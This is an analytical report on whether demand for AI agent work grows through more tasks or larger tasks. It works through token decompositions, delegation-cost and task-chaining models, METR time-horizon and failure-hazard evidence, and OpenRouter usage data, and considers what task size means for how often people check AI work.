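# More AI tasks or larger AI tasks: how demand for AI work grows, and what that does to the bounds on each task

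## Two ways demand for AI work can grow

Demand for AI work is the amount of work that people and firms hand over to AI systems. These systems include chatbots that draft emails and agents, which are programs in which a language model takes actions for its user, such as running commands or editing files. When AI work gets cheaper or better, buyers can hand over more separate pieces of it, larger pieces, or both. Both kinds of growth look much the same to sellers, who bill for tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes, because both use more tokens. They differ in how often a person looks at the work. A lawyer who asks for forty contract summaries one at a time can read each before asking for the next, while a lawyer who asks for a single comparison of all forty contracts sees nothing until it is finished.

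Both kinds of growth were under way by the middle of 2026. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026), written by OpenAI staff and paid contractors, used logs from the company's agent Codex and found that its active users grew more than fivefold in half a year, while the share of individual users who sent at least one request that would take a skilled person over eight hours grew nearly tenfold. Outside coding, *How AI Agents Reshape Knowledge Work* (Yang, Zyskowski and colleagues, 2026) found that people bundled connected jobs into a single request more often with an agent than with an AI search assistant. It is harder to say how much each kind of growth contributed, because most published figures combine the two. Larger tasks seem more likely than a greater number of small ones to loosen the limits on what a single agent may do, although a long task can have firm limits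 and a one-line instruction can have none.

### Tasks, steps and bounds

A *task* is the work an AI does between one point where a person specifies or checks the work and the next. A *step* is the smallest unit of work inside a task, such as a lookup, an edit or a calculation. Suppose someone asks an agent for the three cheapest flights to Lisbon, and the agent runs a dozen searches and compares the prices. This is all one task if the person sees nothing until the list arrives. If the person reads each search result and decides what the agent should look for next, the same dozen searches make a dozen tasks.

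The *number of tasks* is how many separate tasks people delegate in a period. *Task size* is how much work one task contains, usually measured by the time a skilled person would need to do it. The AI's own run time is a poor substitute because it can vary widely between products doing the same job. Yang and colleagues compared sessions that opened with near-identical requests to two Perplexity products, and treated the underlying job as the same. The agent worked for 26 minutes per session and the search assistant for 33 seconds. However, researchers can seldom observe how long a skilled person would take. Johnston and colleagues' task sizes, for example, are an automated classifier's estimates of the hours, based on users' requests.

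A *bounded task* is one whose time, resources, permitted actions and finishing condition are fixed in advance. The idea comes from Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a technical report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Drexler describes advanced AI as a collection of services, which typically aim "to deliver bounded results with bounded resources in bounded times". His standard example is translation. A translation system uses the computation it needs to produce a text in the target language, and the job ends when it returns that text, even though the system might draw on deep knowledge of law or chemistry to choose the right word. Contributors to the wiki of LessWrong, a discussion forum, contrast such services with a general-purpose agent that pursues open-ended goals. Drexler argues that highly capable AI need not take the form of such agents, a claim that others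 dispute.

This report adds permitted actions to Drexler's three bounds because an agent with a small budget of time and computation can still send an email or delete a folder, either of which takes a second.

A task's size does not determine whether it is bounded. Translating a company's whole archive might take a skilled person a year, but the task is still bounded if the files, budget and deadline are fixed. "Keep the website running" might need five minutes of work a week, but it has no finishing condition.

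### Four factors behind a token count

Most of the public data on AI use comes in tokens, or in money that buyers paid for tokens. A token count is the product of four quantities:

**tokens used = users × tasks per user × human-hours per task × tokens per human-hour**

Users multiplied by tasks per user gives the number of tasks. Human-hours per task is task size. Tokens per human-hour is the *compute per unit of work*, or how much text the model reads and writes for each hour of work that a skilled person would otherwise have done. The equation holds by definition as long as each factor is a ratio of totals (all hours divided by all tasks, all tokens divided by all hours). It fails for medians, so one can't use a study's figures for the median user's tokens and the median task's length as factors.

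Take an invented company that sells access to an agent. All the figures in the table are made up for the purpose.

| Factor | Before | After | Multiplied by | Share of the growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 1,000 | 2,000 | 2 | 22% |
| Tasks per user per month | 10 | 30 | 3 | 35% |
| Human-hours per task | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 22% |
| Tokens per human-hour | 100,000 | 200,000 | 2 | 22% |
| **Tokens per month** | **500 million** | **12 billion** | **24** | **100%** |

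The shares in the last column use logarithms, which turn a product into a sum: ln 24 = ln 2 + ln 3 + ln 2 + ln 2, or 3.18 = 0.69 + 1.10 + 0.69 + 0.69. Each factor's share is its own logarithm divided by the total, so task size accounts for 0.69 / 3.18, or 22%. The shares add up to 101% because of rounding.

Without logarithms, the share of growth attributed to each change depends on the order in which the changes are counted. Suppose the volume grows from one unit to 24, an increase of 23 units, and task size doubles along the way. If the doubling is counted first, it takes the volume from one unit to two and seems to explain one of the 23 units. If the same doubling is counted last, it takes the volume from 12 units to 24 and seems to explain 12 of them.

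In this example the number of tasks rose sixfold, which accounts for 56% of the growth. Task size and compute per unit of work each account for 22%. An outsider who saw only the 24-fold rise in tokens could not work out this breakdown, because the same rise could come from users sending 24 times as many short requests, or from a new model using 24 times as many tokens on each job while users changed nothing.

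### Larger tasks and more compute on the same task

That second company is the reason for keeping tokens per human-hour as a separate factor. Ryan Greenblatt (2026), in *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, gives two reasons why AI systems now spend more on each job. They complete larger tasks, which would also cost more if a person did them. They also use more compute on a task of a given size, relative to what a person would charge. He uses "inference scaling" only for the second, and tests for it by measuring the cost of the AI's work as a fraction of the human cost.

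Suppose a one-hour job would cost $100 if a person did it, and an AI does it for $2, or 2% of the human cost. If the buyer then gives the AI a ten-hour job and pays $20, the task is larger, but the fraction is still 2% because both costs have risen tenfold. If the buyer instead pays $20 for the original one-hour job, perhaps because the model now tries several approaches and compares them, the fraction rises to 20%. The buyer has handed over no more work than before, and the person checks the result just as often.

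Greenblatt draws a graph, using made-up data, with the budget on one axis and the length of task that a system can finish half the time on the other. For people the line is straight, since a job twice as long costs twice as much in wages. He expects a model's line to be similarly straight for short tasks and then flatten out, so that extra spending buys very little extra length. Better models make the straight part cheaper and longer. This progress can continue without AI work becoming more expensive relative to human work, whereas gains from spending more along the flat part run out once the AI costs as much as a person. He suspected that most of the progress of 2025 had come from better and longer straight parts, with some exceptions such as the gold-medal results at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

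He was disagreeing with the philosopher Toby Ord's *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025), which did use measurements. Ord took a published chart from METR, an organisation that tests how long a task AI systems can complete, and read off the cost per human-equivalent hour. This is the cost of completing the longest task the model can do half the time, divided by the hours a person would need for it. At their cheapest points, the models ranged from 40 cents an hour (Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5) to $40 an hour (OpenAI's o3), compared with about $120 for a human software engineer. Models that managed longer tasks tended to cost more per hour even at those cheapest points. The hourly cost rose steeply as tasks approached the limit of what each model could do, with o3 costing about $350 an hour on tasks of an hour and a half.

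Ord's figures for GPT-5 can be put into the four-factor equation. The model cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and about $120 an hour on two-hour tasks, or roughly $10 and $240 per task. The longer task is 2.7 times as long and costs about 25 times as much. On the logarithmic count, task size accounts for 31% of the increase and compute per hour for 69%. Ord called his evidence moderate because the chart covered few models and METR may have used estimated prices for OpenAI's. A uniform error in the price would not change the ratio between GPT-5's two figures. All of these models are from 2025 or earlier, so the dollar amounts are out of date, but the shape of the curve still matters.

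If costs behave as Ord's chart suggests, two of the four factors move together, because a buyer who hands over longer tasks also raises the tokens spent on each hour of work. The "task size" entry in a breakdown like the one above then understates how much the longer tasks raised the token count. One reader argued in a reply to Greenblatt that cost may grow faster than size because much real work is poorly specified, and an agent without an experienced employee's tacit knowledge explores more wrong approaches as the task gets bigger.

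But software can reduce the compute used per unit of work, and reduce it most on the largest tasks, even if what people ask for stays the same. *Delegent*, a program from 2026, runs a large model that hands the work of finding and checking to a small one. *Delegent* (2026) reports that on coding tasks that took the large model fewer than 25 calls, the large model cost about 60% as much as when it worked alone. On tasks that took more than 200 calls, it cost about a quarter as much. These figures leave out the small model's own cost.

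### Two hundred hours of work, cut three ways

The number of tasks can also rise as their size falls, or the reverse, while the total amount of work stays fixed. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a firm gives its agents work that would take skilled people 200 hours a month, and that one step is about a minute of a skilled person's time.

| Tasks per month | Size of each task | Human checks | Steps between checks |
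|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 30 minutes | 400 | 30 |
| 100 | 2 hours | 100 | 120 |
| 25 | 8 hours | 25 | 480 |

If tokens per human-hour stay the same, all three rows use the same number of tokens and bring the seller the same revenue. The firm gets 12,000 steps in each. In the top row, a person looks at the work 400 times, so a mistake can continue for at most 30 steps before somebody has a chance to notice it, compared with 480 steps in the bottom row.

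The effort spent on checking depends on how long each check takes as well as on the number of checks. If every check takes ten minutes, the firm spends about 67 hours a month on review in the top row and about four in the bottom one, which is a strong reason to prefer large tasks. But ten minutes is not long to review a full day's work. If a proper review takes a tenth of the time a person would have needed to do the work, the firm spends 20 hours on review in every row, and large tasks save no review time.

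Running agents side by side does not make tasks larger. If the firm started all 25 eight-hour tasks on Monday morning, it would raise its *concurrency*, the number of agents one person has running at the same time, but the tasks would stay the same size.

### Choosing the unit

The table depends on what counts as one task, which company logs do not record. They record turns (the agent's work between one human message and its next stop), sessions, requests, or tickets in a project tracker. The same growth can appear as more tasks or as larger tasks, depending on which of these units one counts as a task.

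Johnston and colleagues found that the first turn in a Codex conversation was more than twice as likely as the fourth to ask for over an hour of skilled work. People seem to open with the broad job and follow up with corrections. Suppose a conversation starts with a four-hour request and continues with three half-hour fixes. It is four tasks averaging about 1.4 hours if each turn counts as a task, or one 5.5-hour task if the whole conversation does. If users start adding two more small fixes to every conversation, average task size falls by the first count and rises by the second.

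Of the units in common use, the turn comes closest to the definition of a task, because a person usually reads the result before writing the next message. Even a turn can contain a human checkpoint. *How AI Agents Reshape Knowledge Work*, a newsletter account of the Perplexity study by its first author, jeremyzyang, reports that 38% of the agent's sessions paused for the user at least once. Some pauses were for clarifying questions, and the user's answer is a new specification, so it starts a new task. More were for approval, where the user may judge a single action and see little of the work behind it. Whether an approval counts as a check depends on what was on the screen, which the published figures do not cover. jeremyzyang calls sessions an "imperfect proxy" for tasks, since a user may spread one task over several sessions or do several unrelated tasks in one.

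The number of requests is a flawed measure for a different reason. Someone using a search assistant to plan a product launch may send ten queries and combine the answers by hand. An agent can break the same job into parts itself, so the user sends one larger request. The amount of work has not increased, but the task is larger by the definition above, because a person no longer looks at the work at nine points along the way.

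Counting tasks inside the agent can produce the opposite error. Many agents now start subagents, further copies of a model that each take on part of the job. On a set of long coding tasks in *Delegent*, OpenAI's GPT-6.1-Sol, working without the cost-saving program, started subagents on 98% of the tasks. The subagents made more calls to the model than the main agent did and accounted for 53% of the cost. A log that counted each agent run separately would show many small jobs when a person had assigned one large one. Retries also make the count ambiguous, since a job that fails twice and then succeeds is three tasks when counted by requests and one expensive task when counted by finished jobs.

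Even with the unit settled, some measures of task size rise when only the number of tasks grows. The nearly tenfold rise in the Codex data refers to users who sent *at least one* very large request. Suppose the share of requests that are this large stays fixed at one in a hundred. If users go from ten requests a month to fifty, their chance of sending at least one large request rises from about 10% to about 40%, so the measure goes up fourfold with no change in task size. Some of the Codex rise could come from users sending more requests, although a tenfold rise would take a great many more.

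A *standing task*, an instruction that keeps triggering work and has no finishing condition, fits none of these units well. An example is "watch this inbox and answer routine questions". If forty emails arrive every day and each would take a person three minutes, a month of this is 1,200 tasks of three minutes each, or one task of 60 hours. If a task is instead measured by where people step in, its size depends on supervision. When someone reviews the replies once a week, each task is a week's worth of email, or 14 hours of work. If nobody ever reviews them, the task has no end and therefore no size. Such work may also be absent from logs. Johnston and colleagues left out turns that were not interactive, such as those started by a batch script, when they measured how long agents ran, so a standing task run from a script would not appear in their run times.

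### Other meanings of "extensive margin"

Economists often split growth into an *extensive margin*, meaning more units, and an *intensive margin*, meaning more per unit. If the unit is a task, demand for AI work grows on the extensive margin when there are more tasks and on the intensive margin when tasks get larger. Several papers on AI adoption use these terms with a different unit, so their results do not apply to this split.

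Johnston and colleagues define the extensive margin as whether a person who uses either ChatGPT or Codex uses Codex at all, and the intensive margin as the share of output tokens that comes from Codex. *Organizational Technology Ladders* (2026) defines the extensive margin for firms, as whether a firm's job adverts mention generative AI at least once. In the survey paper *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (2026), the intensive margin is how often, and for how many hours a day, existing AI users use it at work. *The Directions of Technical Change* (2026), a theoretical model, defines the extensive margin as the set of directions in which a worker adopts a tool, and the intensive margin as the choice between partial and all-in use.

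In the first two papers, the extensive margin roughly corresponds to the "users" factor of the equation, and the intensive margin covers everything else. If a worker goes from five short requests a day to fifty of the same length, the number of tasks rises tenfold while task size stays the same. In the survey paper's terms, the whole increase is on the intensive margin.

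## What economic models predict when AI work gets cheaper

Whether cheaper AI work brings more tasks or larger ones depends on whether the time a person spends on each task falls or the cost of each step the agent carries out. Writing the request and checking the result may take about as long for a small job as for a large one. Two models from 2026 formalize both factors. Yang and colleagues, in their Perplexity study, model a person choosing which jobs to hand over. Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, model a firm choosing how much work AI does before anybody checks it. Neither paper addresses whether the number of tasks or their size will grow faster, but their formulas provide much of the answer.

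### Fixed costs and costs per step

Yang and colleagues suppose that a person can do any job with either a chat assistant or an agent. Either way, the cost has the same form:

**cost of a task = fixed cost + (cost per step × number of steps)**

The chat assistant has a low fixed cost, because typing a question takes a moment. But the person must then plan each step, read the answer and act on it, so every step is expensive. The agent has a higher fixed cost, because the person has to specify the whole job and later review the result, and a lower cost per step. Yang and colleagues assume both differences. It follows that the agent is cheaper only for jobs above a certain size:

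**threshold in steps = (agent's fixed cost − assistant's fixed cost) ÷ (assistant's cost per step − agent's cost per step)**

In an invented example, the agent takes 12 minutes per task plus 1 minute per step, and the assistant takes 2 minutes plus 5 minutes per step. The agent is faster above a threshold of 10 / 4, or 2.5 steps. A two-step job takes 12 minutes with the assistant and 14 with the agent, while a ten-step job takes 52 minutes with the assistant and 22 with the agent. In one hour, the person can finish a job of at most 11 steps with the assistant or 48 with the agent.

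Now suppose the agent gets cheaper, either because people need less time to brief and review it or because each step costs less.

| Agent's fixed cost | Agent's cost per step | Agent is cheaper from | Three-step jobs per hour | Largest job in an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 minutes | 1 minute | 3 steps | 4 | 48 steps |
| 6 minutes | 1 minute | 2 steps | 6 | 54 steps |
| 12 minutes | 0.2 minutes | 3 steps | 4 | 240 steps |

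Halving the fixed time per task brings in small tasks and hardly changes the largest one. Cutting the time per step to a fifth lets the largest task have five times as many steps and hardly affects the small ones. This is because the fixed time is 12 of the 15 minutes that a three-step task takes, but only 12 of the 60 minutes that a 48-step task takes.

The person also has to decide which jobs to do. In the model each job has a value, which never falls as the number of steps rises, and a half-finished job is worth nothing. The person picks the set of jobs with the highest total value that fits the budget. Yang and colleagues illustrate this with four jobs of 1, 2, 3 and 10 steps and a budget of 87 units. The assistant costs 1 unit plus 17 per step, and the agent costs 18 plus 1 per step. With only the assistant, the person does the two-step and three-step jobs, which use up the budget. The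 ten-step job would cost 171 units. Once the agent is available, the two-step and three-step jobs cost 41 units, and the remaining 46 are exactly enough to do the ten-step job with the agent and the one-step job with the assistant.

In this example, the number of tasks doubles from two to four and the average task grows from 2.5 steps to 4. On the logarithmic count from the previous section, the number of tasks accounts for about 60% of the growth in total steps and task size for about 40%.

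In the same model, the number of tasks can also fall. Using the 12-minute and 2-minute figures again, suppose someone with a free hour has five two-step jobs worth 20 each and one 48-step job worth 200. With only the assistant, the five small jobs fill the hour. With the agent, the large job also fills the hour and is worth twice as much as the five combined, so the person does it instead, and the number of tasks falls from five to one. Yang and colleagues prove only that adding an agent never lowers the total value of the work a person completes, or the value of the most valuable job the person has time for. They also split the gains into an "intensive" part, which is the time saved on jobs the person was already doing, and an "extensive" part, which covers jobs the person takes up or drops. Both parts can include jobs of any size, so the split doesn't separate larger tasks from more tasks.

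The model cannot determine how large a task should be, because each job has a fixed number of steps and the agent always completes it. Only the budget limits task size. In practice, a person with a thousand-step project can give it to the AI whole or in a hundred pieces, and the choice depends on how often the AI fails.

### Chains of steps with one check at the end

Demirer and colleagues model a firm's production as a sequence of steps. A person can do a step by hand, AI can do it and a person can check the result, or AI can do it and pass the result unchecked to the next AI step. A run of AI steps with a single human check at the end is a *chain*. A chain counts as one task by the definition used here, since a person specifies it at the start and sees the work again only at the end. In their example, a data scientist asks AI to find the data, run the analysis and draft the report, and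 then reads only the report.

AI succeeds at each step with some probability, and the chain succeeds only if every step does. If the check shows a failure, the AI starts the chain again, and this continues until an attempt succeeds. An attempt that succeeds one time in four takes four tries on average, so:

**expected human time for a chain = time for one check ÷ (success rate of step 1 × success rate of step 2 × … × success rate of the last step)**

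Demirer and colleagues give an example with three steps. Their times have no unit, but one can read them as minutes.

| Step | Time by hand | Time to prompt and check AI once | AI's success rate | Cheapest way to do the step alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 25 | 25 | 95% | By hand, 25 |
| Middle | 6 | 3.5 | 30% | By hand, 6 |
| Last | 8 | 4 | 90% | AI, 4 / 0.9 = 4.4 |

Choosing the fastest method for each step takes 35.4 minutes in total. Giving all three steps to AI as one chain takes 4 / (0.95 × 0.3 × 0.9), or 15.6 minutes on average. The chain fails about three times in four, but each failure adds only another 4 minutes of checking, and nobody spends 25 minutes on the first step.

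In the best arrangement, AI does the middle step even though a person could do it more cheaply, because that step lies between the expensive first step and the final check, and doing it by hand would break the chain. If AI did only the middle and last steps as a chain, they would cost 14.8, compared with 10.4 for doing them separately. Both arrangements hand AI one task, but that task grows from one step to three.

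As AI improves, the work people hand over to it therefore changes in jumps. Demirer and colleagues give an example with two steps, one easy and one hard, in which AI quality rises from 0 to 1. AI's success rate equals its quality on the easy step and the 11th power of its quality on the hard step. Below a quality of 0.5, the firm uses no AI. Between 0.5 and about 0.92, it gives AI the easy step, and above that it has AI do both steps as one chained task. So the number of AI tasks rises first, from zero to one, and then the task doubles in size. Between the two thresholds, improvements in AI lower the firm's costs without changing which steps it hands over.

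The order of the steps also affects whether using AI saves time. Suppose a project has two steps that suit AI fairly well (8 minutes by hand, 6 to check AI's work, 70% success) and two that don't (6 by hand, 3.5 to check, 30% success). If the two kinds alternate, the fastest plan uses no AI and takes 28 minutes. If the two suitable steps are adjacent, AI can do them as a chain with one check, and the total falls to about 24 minutes.

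### Evidence from real workflows

Demirer and colleagues tested three predictions of the model on two collections of workflows. The first is the US Department of Labor's database of occupations, which lists the tasks in each job but not their order, so the researchers asked a language model, GPT-5-mini, to supply the order. The second is a catalogue of business processes from the American Productivity & Quality Center, in which practitioners wrote down 13,482 steps in order. To find out which steps AI carries out, the researchers used data from Anthropic that match conversations with its chatbot Claude to tasks in the occupations database. They then gave each business process step the label of the most similar task.

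The model predicts that AI-executed steps come in runs. The average run was 1.45 steps long in the occupations data and 1.16 in the business processes. Both figures are small, but larger than the researchers got by shuffling the order of steps, or by swapping steps between similar workflows, a thousand times each.

They also compared similar activities across different occupations. An activity was about 11 percentage points more likely to be AI-executed if the step just before it was, and the same held for the step just after. The gap shrank to between 4 and 6 points when they compared only jobs in the same family or activities of the same detailed type. In these narrower comparisons, whether AI executed the steps two places away made no detectable difference.

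In their last test, Demirer and colleagues checked whether firms use less AI when the steps that suit it are scattered. In the business processes, AI use was lower by about a quarter to a third of a standard deviation for each standard deviation of scatter. In the occupations data, the effect was too small to distinguish from zero. They suggest that the language model ordered occupational tasks too roughly for the effect to show, and note that none of their tests establishes cause.

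These results support the view that AI use clusters, but they are weaker evidence for chains. The Claude data pool many users' conversations, so two neighbouring steps can both count as AI-executed even if different people did them on different days and checked each one. The analysis also had to treat automated steps and checked steps alike. A "step" in these data is a whole duty, such as preparing a type of report, which may contain hundreds of steps that each take about a minute. The average run of 1.45 duties is therefore a poor measure of how much work AI does between two human checks.

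### The cheapest task size

The chaining formula also gives the cheapest way to cut up a long project, although the paper does not work it out. The arithmetic from here on is this report's own. Suppose all steps are alike, AI succeeds at each with probability *q*, and one check takes the same time however long the task is. If each task has *n* steps, the human time per step is:

**time for one check ÷ (n × qⁿ)**

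Longer tasks spread each check over more steps, which raises *n*, but they also fail more often, which lowers *qⁿ*. The cost is lowest where *n × qⁿ* is highest. Setting the derivative to zero gives 1 + n ln q = 0, so:

**n = −1 / ln q**

The cheapest task size is about 10 steps if AI succeeds at 90% of steps, 100 steps at 99%, and 1,000 steps at 99.9%, so it grows tenfold with each tenfold cut in the failure rate. If the amount of work stays the same, the number of tasks falls by the same factor. A project of 1,000 steps would need about 100 tasks at 90%, 10 at 99%, and one at 99.9%.

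Demirer and colleagues derive an approximate rule from their proofs for when to stop adding steps to a chain and start a new one. The chain should grow only while its chance of success stays high enough. With identical steps and a fixed checking time, that threshold is 37% (1/e), so a task of the cheapest size takes about 2.7 attempts on average.

The formula for *n* does not include the time for one check. Halving that time halves the cost of the project but does not change the best task size, so in this version of the model only better reliability makes tasks larger.

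The number of tasks can still rise if people ask for more work. When AI goes from 99% to 99.9% reliability, the human time per step falls to a tenth. If people respond by handing over ten times as much work, the number of tasks stays the same and each is ten times as large. If they hand over three times as much, the number of tasks falls by 70%, and if they hand over thirty times as much, it triples. Economists call the strength of this response the price elasticity of demand. The number of tasks rises only if the elasticity is above one, in which case people in this model also spend more total time checking AI work than before.

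### When checking takes longer for larger tasks

The assumption that a check takes the same time for 10 steps as for 1,000 may be close to true for code with a good set of automatic tests, but most larger tasks need a longer review. Demirer and colleagues raise this in a footnote and argue that chaining is still worthwhile as long as the extra checking for each added step takes less work than doing that step separately. That is right, but the extra checking greatly affects how long the chains should be.

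Suppose a check takes 10 minutes plus 1 minute for every step. The cheapest size then satisfies:

**n × (n + 10) = 10 ÷ (−ln q)**

| AI's success rate per step | Check takes a fixed time | Check takes 10 minutes plus 1 per step | Check takes 1 minute per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 steps | 6 steps | 1 step |
| 99% | 100 steps | 27 steps | 1 step |
| 99.9% | 1,000 steps | 95 steps | 1 step |

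In the middle column, a tenfold cut in failures makes the task about 3.5 times as large, rather than ten times. In the last column, checking time is purely proportional to task length, so a longer task saves no checking time and fails more often. People should then check after every step, however reliable the AI becomes, and all growth in AI work would come as more tasks.

Checking time that grows with task size also changes how much extra demand it takes to raise the number of tasks. In the middle column, moving from 99% to 99.9% reliability cuts the human time per step only from about 1.8 minutes to 1.2, because it can never go below one minute. The number of tasks would rise only if people responded to this price cut of about a third by handing over more than 3.5 times as much work, which requires an elasticity above three. A moderate checking time per step therefore keeps tasks much smaller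 than the fixed-time formula suggests, but also makes their number less likely to rise when reliability improves.

The minute per step can also represent the price of the AI's work, converted into minutes of the person's wage, because a failed attempt wastes both. Demirer and colleagues set that price to zero because many firms pay a flat subscription. If the firm pays for each step instead, cheaper AI makes tasks larger. At 99% reliability, lowering the cost per step from one minute to a tenth of a minute raises the cheapest size from 27 steps to 62, but it can't exceed 100 steps even if the AI's work is free. Halving the fixed ten minutes instead lowers the cheapest size from 27 steps to 20. This agrees with the delegation-cost model, in which a lower fixed cost adds small tasks and a lower cost per step adds long ones.

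### Failures that are not independent

All of these sizes depend on the assumption that each step fails independently and at the same rate. Toby Ord made the same assumption in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), proposing that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of human-equivalent work. Doubling a task's length then squares the chance of success. METR defines an agent's 50% time horizon as the length of task that it completes half the time. If the risk is constant and checking time is fixed, the cheapest task length is always 1.44 times that horizon. Yang and colleagues cite a 50% horizon of roughly 12 hours for leading models, so the cheapest tasks would be about 17 hours long, and most would fail on the first attempt.

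METR's figures fit poorly with the assumption that the risk of failure stays constant throughout a task. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) reports that the length of task that models complete 80% of the time is 4 to 6 times shorter than the length they complete 50% of the time. Constant risk would make it only about 3 times shorter. Ord has since given up the hypothesis, concluding in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that the risk of failure falls as a task continues.

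Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that a curve of success rates against task length can't establish whether the risk of failure falls as an agent works through a task. Suppose some tasks are easy and others are hard, and the risk within each is constant. As tasks get longer, more of the successes come from the easy ones, so the average risk appears to fall even though it falls within no single task. Running the same task several times gives more information. Zhao applied this to METR's data and found that, for five frontier models in an older release, the results suggested a rising risk rather than a falling one. In the newer release, the result depended on how METR had obtained the human times. Zhao warns that all of this rests on assumptions that the data can't verify.

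If the risk falls as a task goes on, long tasks are more worthwhile than the formula implies, and if it rises, they are less worthwhile.

The same data raise a more practical problem for the chaining model, where the AI tries again until it succeeds. Zhao cites an analysis in which the agent either succeeded every time or failed every time in 83% of METR's sets of repeated runs, compared with about 60% expected if the runs were independent. An agent that has failed a task once is therefore likely to fail it again, and a second attempt is less likely to succeed than in the model.

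In the extreme case, retrying never helps. The person checks the result once, for 10 minutes, and does the whole task by hand if it is wrong, at 1 minute per step. At 99% reliability per step, the task size that takes the least human time per step is then about 38 steps, compared with 100 under the chaining formula. At 99.9%, it is about 105 steps, compared with 1,000. At 90%, using AI isn't worthwhile for any task size. Real cases probably lie somewhere between this extreme and the chaining formula.

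### Errors that get past the check

The chaining model assumes that a check always finds the error. Suppose instead that it misses one bad result in ten, that AI succeeds at 99% of steps, and that people keep sending work back until it passes. About 1% of accepted results are then wrong when tasks have 10 steps, and about 15% when they have 100. A 1,000-step project would therefore end up with about one bad task if its tasks have 10 steps, and one or two if they have 100. Using 100-step tasks raises the number of bad ones by less than half, but the amount of work in them about fourteenfold. If somebody has to redo that work or pay for the damage, the cheapest task length is shorter than it would be if only checking time mattered.

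The person who decides how much to check AI work may not be the one who loses most from errors. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who can do a job by hand, hand it to AI, or hand it over and check the result. Checking harder catches more errors, but each extra bit of effort catches fewer and adds a greater burden. The institution judges only the outcome. In the paper's default example, the worker gains 8 from a success and loses 6 from a failure, while the institution gains 14 or loses 12. The worker succeeds 75% of the time and the AI 65%. If the effort of working by hand lowers the worker's payoff by 2.5, the job is worth 2.0 to the worker when done by hand and 3.1 when handed over unchecked. Handing it over lowers its value to the institution from 6.75 to 4.9. A worker who is bad at spotting errors will hand the job over and skip the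 check, even when everyone judges the AI's abilities correctly.

Huang and colleagues don't vary the size of the task, but their model indirectly suggests that a firm which carries the liability has a reason to require more frequent reviews than its staff would choose, and so to keep tasks smaller. In Demirer and colleagues' chaining model, when firms can redesign jobs, the person at the end of a chain needs only the skill to check the last step. They count this as a saving because less skilled workers cost less, but the reviewer may not be able to tell whether the earlier steps were right.

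Errors can make long tasks more expensive, but less so when people can correct them without starting again. A mistake at step 3 of 100 can spoil the 97 steps built on it, and a firm that pays for the AI's work pays for all of them. But a reviewer who finds one wrong figure in a long report can often ask for just that figure to be fixed. Codex users seem to do this when they follow a broad opening request with smaller ones. Demirer and colleagues assume that every failure restarts the whole chain, which overstates the cost of long tasks wherever partial repairs work.

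### Work that neither model covers

Both models assume a fixed supply of possible work. Yang and colleagues give the person a finite list of jobs, and Demirer and colleagues say in a footnote that they leave out the creation and disappearance of steps. So neither model can predict how much additional work people want once it gets cheaper, which matters most for the split between more tasks and larger ones. For example, someone who used to skip a weekly competitor report because it took a day may start asking for one every morning.

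Both also assume that the cost per step stays constant as a task gets longer. If that cost rises steeply near the limit of what a model can do, as it does in the prices Ord collected, the cheapest task is further below that limit than either formula implies.

The models also leave out waiting and concurrency. In the delegation-cost model, a person has an hour and spends a minute of it on each step the agent takes, but an agent that runs for an hour in the background may take up none of the person's attention. If people can start ten agents and do something else, the number of tasks can grow without any of them getting larger or cheaper, until reviewing the results takes up their whole day. In the long-run version of the chaining model, firms can reorganize jobs around AI. Demirer and colleagues don't predict whether jobs then get broader or narrower, because AI lowers both the cost of combining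 tasks in one job and the cost of passing work between people.

Neither model includes permissions. In both, a chain of 100 database lookups costs the same as a chain of 100 payments if the steps are equally reliable and quick to check, although a firm would want to approve the payments much more often. The human check appears in both models only as a cost, and a later section covers its value as a safeguard.

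Standing tasks don't fit the models either. They have no last step where the check could go, so the chaining formula can't assign them a cost or a best length, and the delegation-cost model can't assign them a number of steps.

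## What token sales and code output show

The models leave out new demand, so evidence on it has to come from records of what people bought and made. The useful records give both a count and a size. Sellers of tokens know how many requests they served and how long each one was, and software teams know how many changes they accepted and how many lines each one touched. But requests and code changes aren't the same as tasks.

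### Requests and their length on OpenRouter

The largest public body of token records comes from OpenRouter, a company that lets developers use several hundred models from many sellers through one account. Its chief operating officer, Chris Clark, expected it to process about 28 trillion tokens in a week, or roughly 1% of the world's total, according to SaaStr's *Agents just passed humans in token usage*. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski, 2026) puts the share at about 2%. Developers and start-ups are heavily over-represented among its customers, so the records are a poor guide to how an insurance office uses AI.

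Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (2025) analysed more than 100 trillion tokens of this traffic in *State of AI*, without access to the text. The average prompt, meaning everything the model reads before replying, grew from about 1,500 tokens in early 2024 to over 6,000 in late 2025, and the average reply from about 150 to 400. They treat length as "a proxy for task complexity and interaction depth".

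Their published figures don't include the number of requests, but one can estimate its growth. Using OpenRouter's own records, Borri and colleagues found that weekly tokens rose about 1,370-fold, from 11.4 billion in the first week of 2024 to 15.6 trillion in April 2026. If the average request had stayed at its late-2025 length, about 3.9 times the earlier one, the number of requests would have risen about 350-fold. Measured logarithmically, longer requests would then explain 19% of the growth in tokens. Even if requests had quadrupled in length again by April, length would explain only 38%. Much of the rest is OpenRouter's growth from a very small base.

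A rise in requests on OpenRouter can come from larger tasks as well as from more tasks. Each request is one call to a model, and an agent makes a new call for each round of work, so a single fifty-step job adds about fifty requests.

The average prompt length is also hard to interpret because the mix of work changed. Aubakirova and colleagues report that programming prompts routinely exceeded 20,000 tokens, while prompts in other categories stayed short and fairly flat in length. Over 2025, programming grew from about 11% of tokens to more than half. If programming prompts had always been 20,000 tokens long and all others 1,500, that shift alone would have raised the average prompt from about 1,700 tokens to 2,800.

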